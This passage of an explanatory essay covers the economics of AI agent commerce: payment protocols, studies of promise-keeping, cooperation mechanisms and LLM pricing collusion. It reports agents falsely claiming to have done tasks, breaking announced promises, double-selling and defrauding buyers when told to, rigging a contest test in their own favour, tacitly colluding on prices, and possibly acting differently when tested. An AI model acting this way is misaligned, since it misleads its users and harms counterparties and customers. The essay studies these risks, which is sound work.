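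Even then, a vendor may not want the most cooperative agent when its customers have conflicting goals. In several of the translation runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two gave up what their users had asked for. A company that owned all three agents would probably be pleased to have one fast program and no more sabotage. If three customers had each hired one agent, two would have paid for an agent that abandoned its task, and they might look for a more stubborn one next time.

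## Do markets produce agents that keep their promises?

When two agents agreed on $65 for the folding bike, one promised to pay and the other to hand over the bike. Their principals were colleagues who met to make the exchange, so neither promise needed much to back it up. Between strangers, the buyer might later deny having approved the payment, and the seller might send a bike in worse condition than described, or no bike at all. The seller might also promise to replace the latch if it fails within a year, and the buyer would have to decide at the time of the sale whether to believe that.

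These worries need different remedies. *Authorisation* is proof that a principal approved a payment, *performance* is delivery of what an agent promised, and *commitment*, as before, means making a promise about future conduct believable. Companies have made by far the most progress on authorisation.

### One purchase, signature by signature

In 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. Its original documentation gives the example of a user who wants two tickets near the stage at a Las Vegas concert, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and *Flow Examples*, covers purchases like this one, made while the user is away.

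The agent writes down the user's limits. The user approves them on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, so the agent can't misreport what the user agreed to. Once the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the system signs the limits cryptographically. The signed limits contain the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire soon after the agent is due to finish.

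When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs an order with the items and the price. The agent signs its acceptance, which includes a digital fingerprint of the shop's order, so neither side can later substitute a different order. The user's wallet provider checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks the order the same way before taking the money through its payment processor. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt. The agent may not use the same limits for another order unless it receives a rejection.

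These signatures would help to settle some disputes much more than others. The examples come from AP2's original documentation:

| What went wrong | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The user denies approving the purchase | The user's signature | Whether the user approved it |
| The agent chose the wrong item, but the user approved the order | The order with the user's signature | The user accepted the mistake |
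| The agent exceeded the user's limits | The limits beside the order | The agent broke its instructions |
| The shop took the money and sent nothing | The signed order and the payment receipt | The shop owed the goods |

AP2 therefore secures authorisation, but no step in the protocol checks whether the tickets arrive. It helps with performance only by recording what the shop promised. *AP2 Mandates*, part of UCP, a wider shopping standard that uses AP2, describes one of the agent's signed proofs as protecting the business and the other as protecting the funds. A buyer whose tickets never arrive must rely on the same complaints process as any other card customer.

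Each card network or wallet provider sets its own rules for who bears the loss. AP2's designers want it to fall on the user, the shop or the card issuer, and only rarely on an agent. The industry hasn't settled this yet. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

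AP2 does even less for commitment. The signed limits bind the agent to its own principal, but the shop can't rely on the agent to buy anything. The original documentation describes something closer to a commitment: a user signs an offer to pay up to 20% more for a jacket in an out-of-stock colour. A shop could place a special order based on that signature, but if it can read the offer, it has little reason to ask for less than the full 20%. AP2's long-term plans include negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents.

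### Why payment companies pay for authorisation

AP2 had more than 60 backers at launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in, and Mastercard contributed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group that will turn both into payment standards, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another that works on how agents prove their identity.

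Other protocols cover related tasks. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* lists ACP, a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe for checkout at participating shops, and x402 and MPP, which handle payments between machines. AP2's messaging builds on Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers communicate and manage tasks, and on the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that shops will need several of these protocols rather than one. None of these protocols is designed to let an agent make binding commitments about its future conduct.

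Payment companies have reason to fund this work because they earn fees on payments and lose money on fraud and disputes. AP2's designers warn that banks may refuse an agent's payment if nobody can prove who approved it. PayPal expects the signed records to protect merchants better in disputes and give card issuers a clearer view of risk. A company that improves authorisation can therefore recover much of the benefit through its existing business.

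Companies are also competing for influence over agentic payments. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to whoever decides what purchasing software may do. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) points out that the donation helps Google stay deeply involved in the field. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers still want to approve purchases themselves, so these companies are building ahead of demand.

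Visa and Mastercard are rivals, as are Google and OpenAI, yet they are writing open standards together. This does little to contradict the economic forecast that methods for independent agents would lag behind, because the card networks are huge platforms that can set conditions for banks and shops. They also agreed on the part of the problem where each of them gains from every extra payment, so their success is weak evidence of how soon anyone will build a method for commitment.

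### Do agents mean what they announce?

Some agents make promises they cannot keep. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done the job in 45.9% of replies, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

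A missed reminder annoys the customer who pays for the agent, so vendors have good reason to prevent it, and better models seem to have fixed much of the problem already. Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages nearly halved their failures. However, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made the promise but didn't use the right tool even when it had it.

Promises to other agents are a harder test, because an agent may gain by breaking one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose its action, with no penalty for breaking its word. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2%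 to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned over 90% of the breaks before announcing.

Some of the broken promises were harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents announced they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. But when models from different companies played together, some treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted for all ten rounds. A customer who found an agent honest in one setting would therefore know little about how it behaves in another.

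Shi, Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers had assigned those promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own.

### A simulated market for second-hand goods

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested promises in a setting much closer to the bicycle sale. They built three markets, each with 100 agents that bought and sold phones, cameras and other goods taken from real eBay listings. One market ran on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini. Agents could haggle, ask for photos, arrange a meeting or a delivery, and rate each other.

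After 30 simulated days, the researchers saved each market and made copies. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents, with their goods and histories, for another seven days. The models were the three above plus GPT-5.4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran once in each market under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 continuations.

The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and protect personal information. Another set added deadlines, such as making three sales within five days. The last set told agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by selling goods they didn't have.

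The platform did little to keep anyone honest. Accepting an offer didn't reserve the item, so a seller could accept several offers for one phone. A sale counted as complete when both sides confirmed it, and the platform didn't verify delivery. Buyers could inspect goods at a meeting, but the inspection returned the quality recorded with the listing, which usually matched the seller's claim.

Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. They did so 71 times, and in 58 cases the double promise ended in a completed sale. This looks more like a failure to keep track of promises than greed, since the same models hardly ever exaggerated an item's condition.

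Deadlines raised the number of committed deals from 1,457 to 1,921 and the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107, with every model making more attempts. At the old rate, 32% more deals would have produced about 94 attempts. Most of the increase therefore came from the extra trade, and the rest came from a somewhat higher rate of attempts per deal. Customers who press their agents for quick results will probably see both effects.

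The instructions to exploit others had a larger effect, though not on every model. The table gives the share of sellers' committed deals that the platform recorded as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated:

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
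| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4's attempts to exaggerate an item's condition rose from two to 677. The version of GPT-5.5 in the study is only seven weeks newer, but its attempts fell from four to three. Something in its training apparently made it much less willing to cheat on request, but it still sold the same item twice about as often as before. A developer can evidently improve an agent's honesty without improving its record-keeping.

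Average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned. One GPT-OSS-120B agent accepted $150 for a vacuum cleaner it didn't have.

### What would a vendor learn from these sales?

A vendor might earn a fee for each completed sale, much as Pactum did under one of its price plans. The exploitative sellers agreed to 1,109 deals and the ordinary ones to 916. Across all deals involving the tested agents, the completion rate was 83% for the exploitative agents and 86% for the ordinary ones. If those rates also held for their sales alone, the exploitative agents completed about 17% more sales. In the vendor's sales data, they would look like the better product. If the vendor trained its next model on whatever closed the most sales, it could easily teach the model to cheat without anyone deciding to.

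The conclusion changes if buyers can refuse bad goods. Wang and colleagues recalculated their results assuming that buyers who inspected an item would discover any problem and reject it. This removes 137 of the ordinary agents' sales and 356 of the exploitative agents'. A vendor that had to refund its fee on those sales would then see about 13% fewer sales from the exploitative agents. The exploitative agents' earnings advantage also nearly disappears, at $18.18 a week against $17.65 for the ordinary agents.

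A fairly simple refund rule would remove most of the reward for cheating, which is good news for anyone who hopes that markets can produce honest agents. But the recalculation assumes that inspections always work and that agents would not change their behavior in response. The study also ran each combination only once, for a week, so its percentages are not estimates of fraud on a real platform.

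### Which arrangements make cooperation pay?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making selfish agents cooperate in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each player to maximise its own points and matched the players in every possible combination.

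Without help, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- *Repetition* brings the same players back together, so each can respond to how the other behaved.
- *Reputation* gives players new partners each round and shows them the partners' past behaviour.
- *Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party, which can cooperate on their behalf if the others have also handed over theirs.
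- *Contracts* make players pay each other depending on what they do.

A contract can make cooperating the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Against a cooperator, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, a player earns 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and still earns 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. The models had to write such contracts themselves and vote on which one to use.

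In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with a sufficiently full history can all sustain full cooperation. In practice they differed greatly. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
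| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, roughly as if customers kept switching to the agents that made them the most money. With no arrangement in place, this competition wiped out the little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it drove out the models that defected. Market pressure can therefore favour agents that cooperate if something else has already made cooperation profitable.

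The Gemini models did best overall and GPT-4o, the oldest model, did worst. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. With contracts, Claude scored only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous to players that defected, but its score rose to 0.80 once those players had become rarer. Most of the models' stated reasons for cooperating were selfish, so the arrangements didn't depend on goodwill.

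Reputation, which online marketplaces rely on most, worked worst. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that reputation did worse than contracts because a contract states what each action will cost, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's history and guess what the partner will do. Tewolde also cautions that the study tested particular designs, and that reputation might work better if agents shared a norm for judging each other's records.

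In all these games, the software enforced every contract and the mediator always did what it had announced, so CoopEval shows that current models can write and use good contracts, but not that anyone will enforce them. Its funders included the Cooperative AI Foundation and the AI Safety Fund, which also supported BazaarBench. Much of the best evidence on whether agents keep promises thus comes from dedicated research, while payment companies have concentrated on signatures.

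### Can a platform replace a trustworthy agent?

The best argument for leaving this problem to the market is that buyers don't need trustworthy agents if they have a good platform. People buy from strangers online every day without knowing whether the sellers are honest. A platform can hold the buyer's payment in *escrow* until the goods arrive. It can also publish ratings, remove cheats and reserve an item as soon as a seller accepts an offer.

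BazaarBench supports much of this argument. When agents had deadlines, the tested buyers completed 170 purchases in which the seller had misdescribed the item, promised it to more than one buyer, or never owned it. In 161 of these, the seller had promised the item to someone else. A platform that reserved items could have prevented most of the 170, however careless the agents were. Escrow would have kept the seller of the nonexistent vacuum cleaner from profiting. A platform that earns fees from both sides has good commercial reasons to provide such protection, and writing a reservation rule is much easier than making every vendor's agent reliable.

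Ratings deter fraud least when a seller doesn't need to come back. The $150 for the vacuum cleaner equals seven and a half weeks of earnings at the ordinary rate of $20 a week. A bad rating deters that fraud only if it costs the seller more than $150 in later business. If the seller plans to leave, or can return under a new name, a bad rating may cost nothing. Escrow still works then, because it doesn't depend on the seller's future business.

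But escrow requires someone to establish whether the seller kept the promise. That is easy for a parcel and fairly easy for a broken latch. It is much harder when a buyer promises to invite a supplier to bid on every future contract, as in Pactum's illustration. The supplier can see whether an invitation arrives, but not whether the buyer seriously considers its bid. A promise not to pass a supplier's prices on to its competitors is similarly hard to check. If nobody can detect a breach, a platform can't punish it, and the supplier has to judge whether the buyer and its agent can be trusted to keep their word.

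Other agents have no platform in common. A buyer's agent might contact a supplier's agent by email, or through a messaging standard that carries offers but doesn't enforce deals. Their principals can sign a contract and go to court if it is broken, which makes sense for a year's supply of steel but not for a second-hand item worth a few dollars. Vendors could build a shared way for agents to make binding commitments in such cases, but each vendor would gain little until many others had adopted it.

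Unlike human traders, software agents could read each other's programs before they act. Game theorists have studied players that do this to check that the other will cooperate in return. Tewolde and colleagues list this among the arrangements they haven't yet tested. A commercial agent would have to show its counterparty the instructions that govern its behaviour, which may include the highest price its customer will pay. The vendor would need a way to prove that the agent will keep a particular promise without revealing the rest. Even then, the other side would have to predict from the instructions what a language model will do, and the agents in BazaarBench were also instructed to be honest.

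## Would anyone pay to prevent rare but costly conflicts between agents?

Vendors will probably neglect rare conflicts that mostly hurt others, as economics predicts. With earlier automated systems, industry often started work on a remedy by itself, but getting everyone to use it usually took an accident and then public money or a public rule.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that could have been better for someone and worse for nobody. Under that definition, even a missed sale is a conflict. The damaging conflicts are those in which the parties also destroy value, for instance by carrying out threats or retaliating.

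Making each agent loyal to its principal doesn't remove this danger, because the principals may want different things. Greater intelligence may not remove it either. Hammond and colleagues point out that adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

### How can loyal, capable agents end up in conflict?

One cause of these conflicts is private information, which also makes perfect bargainers miss some trades. Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries unless the buyer pays more. Only the supplier knows whether it could afford to stop, and its agent might make the threat even if it couldn't. If the buyer's agent mistakes a real threat for a bluff, the deliveries stop and both sides lose.

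Agents can also make incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, they discover only after committing that their demands add up to 120%.

Even agents that want a fair deal may disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players must choose the same plan or get nothing. One plan gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total will insist on the first plan, while an agent that looks after the worse-off player will insist on the second. A third reasonable standard, maximising the product of the two expected payoffs, favours tossing a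 coin between the plans (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either plan). Two companies could therefore each train a reasonable agent and still get nothing because the agents insist on different plans.

Stastny and colleagues found that simple learning agents cooperated much more when they could switch between ideas of fairness. But if an agent accepts whatever idea of fairness the other side holds, the other side's developer has a reason to choose a self-serving one.

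### The one-dollar offer

More data doesn't always help an agent predict its counterparty. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Clifton uses this game in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* to show how a sensible agent can cause a deal to fail. The Alignment Newsletter retells the example with $10.

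Suppose a responder has always rejected offers below $4. It may be building a reputation so that future proposers offer it more, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers, whatever that costs. Both explanations fit every past game equally well, so a proposer could not learn which is right by watching more games.

The difference matters when the two play in private and will never meet again. A responder that cares only about its reputation would accept $1, but a committed one would still refuse. A proposer that offers $4 keeps $6 for certain. If it offers $1, it keeps $9 with probability *p*, where *p* is the chance that the responder cares only about its reputation. The proposer therefore earns more on average by offering $1 if 9*p* > 6, or *p* > 2/3.

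A proposer that is 80% sure the other agent will accept $1 will offer that amount and expect to earn $7.20. If its estimate is accurate, it will lose one deal in five. Taking that risk still serves its principal, so the lost deals don't show that its developer made a mistake.

Clifton explains the problem with two numbers. *F* is how much the responder dislikes an unfair offer, and *I* is how much it expects to gain later by refusing one. In ordinary play it accepts a low offer only if the offer exceeds *F* + *I*, so its behaviour can reveal only their sum. In a one-off game only *F* matters. Vertice's 250,000 contracts could have the same limitation if most come from companies that expected to deal with each other again. To separate *F* from *I*, a developer would need other evidence, such as how the responder behaves when nobody will hear about its choice.

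### Agreeing on the facts before bargaining

Dedicated research has produced some possible remedies. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that agents agree on a description of their situation before they bargain.

Two delivery robots are at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Both are programmed to let the robot with the more urgent load go first, but each estimates the urgency from its own data. If each estimate is equally likely to favour either robot, and the errors are independent, both robots will drive onto the bridge a quarter of the time. Clifton's toy example has the same structure and failure rate. Under his proposal, the robots would share their estimates, average them and follow the result.

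Each robot could then gain by exaggerating. To discourage this, an agent refuses to continue when the other's report is too far from its own. But honest agents' reports sometimes differ that much too, so they will occasionally fall back on their old behaviour and may crash. The method also can't help if both agents share a false belief. In Clifton's example, two sides both underestimate the chance of a false nuclear alarm and so put their weapons on a hair trigger.

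### Replacing the war with something harmless

Another approach lets the agents disagree but makes the disagreement cheaper. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that claim the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who either demands the desert or yields it. The countries' payoffs are as follows (Country 1's first):

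| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand it, they fight a war. They could do without armies, but both arm because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded and get −5, while the invader would get 5.

Now suppose the countries sign a binding agreement to send only unarmed representatives. If both representatives demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1, but each country still rewards its representative as if the outcome were worth −3. The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same decisions. Both countries are therefore better off when both representatives demand the desert, and no worse off otherwise.

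If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the one equilibrium that treats both sides alike, the original game leads to war one time in 16. The agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these odds, because neither loses whatever the representatives do. This is why the method is called a *safe Pareto improvement*. (A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

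The odd reward is essential because if the representatives treated the clash as harmless, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2, because its rival would back down, would then refuse to sign.

The method depends on strong assumptions. Each side must see the other's instructions and know they are binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own and play two games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption may fail for language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its list of agent properties that current models react strongly to how a game is framed. A model might therefore demand more once it reads that the war isn't real.

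*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) is newer work that adds payments between players. In its version of the Chicken Game, both players lose 9 if both dare. The players first choose meaningless tokens, then act and pay each other according to a contract that depends on the tokens. Under this contract, every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The worst result improves from −9 to −2, no result gets worse, and the players have the same incentives as before. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements much more common.

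They also show that if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, rather like insurance, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff isn't fixed. This is still a theorem and not a product, but an insurer or trading firm might profit from preventing a conflict, which would give the market a way to supply the remedy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it argues for more research because early systems, or the people overseeing them, could rule the method out by making crude commitments first. Another risk is that agents demand more once they know that a clash will do little damage, so their counterparties refuse to take part. The charity plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments too readily. Donors fund such work, and the charity was seeking $400,000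 from them towards its 2026 budget.

### Promises and threats need the same ability

All these agreements depend on agents' ability to commit themselves, which Hammond and colleagues call "dual-use". For example, a ransomware victim pays to recover its files only if it believes the hacker will restore them, so a hacker whose promises are more believable can extort more money.

Customers may pay for this kind of power. Suppose pairs of agents divide $100, and some agents can lock in a demand for $60. Two ordinary agents take $50 each. An ordinary agent that meets a locked one accepts $40, and two locked agents get nothing. If a share *q* of counterparties are locked, a locked agent earns 60(1 − *q*) on average and an ordinary one earns 50 − 10*q*. The locked agent earns more as long as *q* is below one in five.

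Customers would therefore keep buying locked agents until a fifth of all agents were locked. One deal in 25 would then fail, and everyone would earn $48 on average instead of $50. No customer could earn more by being the only one to give up the lock. Customers of a vendor that sold the feature early would be satisfied, even though the feature made the whole market poorer.

Threats also become more believable when people can't stop them. Hammond and colleagues describe Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. An agent's principal might likewise remove human approval to show that a demand is final, and then be unable to correct a mistake. People may fail to prevent mistakes even when they can intervene. In 2003, the operators of an American missile defence system had a minute to override it but trusted it, and it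 shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

Banning commitment would also prevent useful contracts. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting where agents may commit themselves and building institutions that favour promises over threats. Reputation systems are one example, because an agent that wanted to be known for carrying out threats would have to accept the losses from doing so and then escape punishment.

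The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Sophia Hatz is meant to help tell these uses apart. It provides 639,830 Swedish kronor (about $65,000) in 2025 and 2026. The project aims to measure the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks at different levels of those capabilities. A vendor has little reason to publish how well its agent can threaten, although it has a commercial reason to show that customers can rely on the same agent's promises.

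### What happened with earlier automated systems?

Computers on the early internet harmed each other by resending lost data. In October 1986, the connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Overloaded equipment was dropping data, and resending it increased the overload. Van Jacobson of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Michael Karels of the University of California wrote software that sent data much more slowly when some went missing, then gradually sped up again.

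Public money paid for most of this. The US Department of Energy funded the laboratory, and the Defense Department had funded much of the university's work on the operating system that spread the remedy. In 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes internet standards, required the method, though it couldn't punish anyone who ignored the requirement. Companies had also worked on the problem. John Nagle had described the danger in 1984 while working on Ford Aerospace's network, and researchers at the computer maker DEC had designed a method of their own. A user could still gain speed by refusing to slow down, but hardly anyone rewrote the software that came with their computer, so making the method the default early on accounted for much of its success.

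Airliners took far longer to get a collision-avoidance system. In 1956, two collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and airlines and manufacturers then spent years on warning devices. Several worked in tests, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines concluded that they would give too many false alarms in busy airspace. The FAA then paid to develop the system now called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

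Congress made the collision-avoidance system TCAS compulsory on larger airliners in 1987, a year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Airlines had to buy the equipment and install it by the end of 1993 at the latest. They had a strong motive to act sooner, because an airline loses a great deal in a crash, but no airline could make other aircraft carry compatible equipment. Even a shared system can fail if people disagree about when to obey it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed a controller's instruction that contradicted it.

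Financial markets had part of a remedy in place before the crash of 6 May 2010. Hammond and colleagues write that US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes that day, and that high-speed trading programs probably didn't cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already built an automatic pause into its futures market. The pause stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover.

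No common rule paused trading in an individual share across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading under its own rules, but orders could go to other exchanges, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the exchanges then wrote a common rule, which the Commission approved five weeks after the crash. Exchanges and brokers paid to implement it. So a private company had built a pause that worked in its own market, but a regulator had to push for one that covered competing markets.

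The delays ranged from five weeks for the share-trading pause to three years for the internet standard and 37 years from the Grand Canyon collision to the TCAS deadline. One likely reason is that the exchanges already had working pauses to copy, while nobody in 1956 had a usable collision warning system. This is a good argument for paying for remedies before an accident. However, these three cases are famous because something went wrong. Any conflicts that companies prevented would have left no accident to remember, so the cases probably make industry look worse than it is.

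### Where does the commercial incentive stop?

Commercial pressure works well on ordinary breakdowns, because vendors can lose their fees and customers can lose their regular suppliers. Vendors can also count failed negotiations, try a change and see within days whether it helped.

Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery, and even the best model prevented collapse only 54% of the time. In another study, all five models tested escalated conflicts between simulated countries. By 2026 Anthropic was running its own tests of conflict between agents, and nearly all runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce. The tests differ, so comparing their results doesn't directly measure progress. But Anthropic's testing counts against the prediction that companies will ignore such conflicts until an accident or a law forces them to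 act.

Skill at settling small disputes may also carry over to large ones, though perhaps not reliably. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiators could be badly overconfident when the stakes are high. They also expect the pressure to break agreements to be greatest in those situations.

Rare conflicts are hard to measure. If a breakdown happens once in a million negotiations, a vendor that thinks it has fixed the problem needs about three million negotiations without a breakdown to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Pactum's campaign agents had run a little over 50,000 negotiations. Simulations are much cheaper, but they help only if the simulated counterparties behave like real ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation also notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

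Customers may not pay much to prevent clashes even if they understand the danger perfectly, because worse clashes make them more careful, which reduces what a complete remedy is worth to them. Suppose that, in the $100 example, a clash between two locked agents also does $950 of damage to each side. Locking in is then profitable only while fewer than one counterparty in 100 is locked, so clashes happen in one in 10,000 deals instead of one in 25. Each clash destroys $2,000, counting the lost deal, but the average cost to each side falls from $2 a deal to 10 cents. Customers would therefore pay at most 10 cents a deal to get rid of the problem.

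That calculation assumes that the two sides bear all the damage and estimate it correctly. If most of the damage falls on others, as in the earlier example of breakdowns, customers have no reason to be so careful. A vendor also can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $50 million that causes $5 billion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so it has little more financial reason to prevent that conflict than one a hundred times smaller.

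Vendors could learn more from near misses, which are presumably much more common than disasters. But when the agents come from different companies, each vendor has only half of the record and a reason to blame the other's product. Someone would have to collect and compare both halves. A government, or an insurer that covered both vendors, might pay for that, but neither vendor would gain much by paying for it alone.

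## Who looks after people outside the deal?

Preventing conflict between agents usually helps bystanders, but sometimes the agents' cooperation harms them. If two shops' agents cooperate to keep prices high, the shops gain and their customers pay more. Customers are counterparties when they buy from a shop, but they are third parties to the understanding between the shops because nobody represented them when it formed.

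### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

Early evidence came from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next period. The agents couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the rival.

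Each unit cost $1 to make. If each firm did the best it could against the other in a single period, both would charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. Under the study's demand formula, moving from the lower price to the higher one would earn the two firms a combined total of about $23 more each period and leave their customers about $39 worse off.

The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions, and prices typically ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions warned against anything that undermined profit, the firms' profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

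The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers restarted the simulations from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, the agent charged more. The agents were predicting how a rival would respond, which is a cooperative skill in other settings. A more advanced model, GPT-5.2, also kept prices high.

Collusion is harder with more competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price in markets with three sellers, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. Collusion also failed when some sellers used an older kind of learning algorithm that couldn't interpret the language models' pricing patterns. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when their two firms used different pricing agents, so variety doesn't reliably protect customers. Many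 real markets have only a few sellers. Some air routes, for example, have only two or three airlines, and Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Replacing a colluding agent may not help either. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents colluded in three of five markets, while prices in the other two stayed above what a monopolist would charge. The researchers then continued the three colluding markets for ten periods with one or both agents replaced. The old pattern mostly disappeared, but only because the new agents started by pricing above the monopoly level. Customers can therefore face high prices because agents judge poorly, as well as because they cooperate.

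*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. According to the survey, a company can't detect collusion just by reading its agents' reasoning. In one study, the model whose written reasoning was most faithful still charged more than the competitive price.

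Giving each customer an agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without any agreement between them. In Microsoft's simulated market, several models tended to accept the first offer, which is the kind of bias that platforms and sellers could exploit.

### Cartels among vending machines

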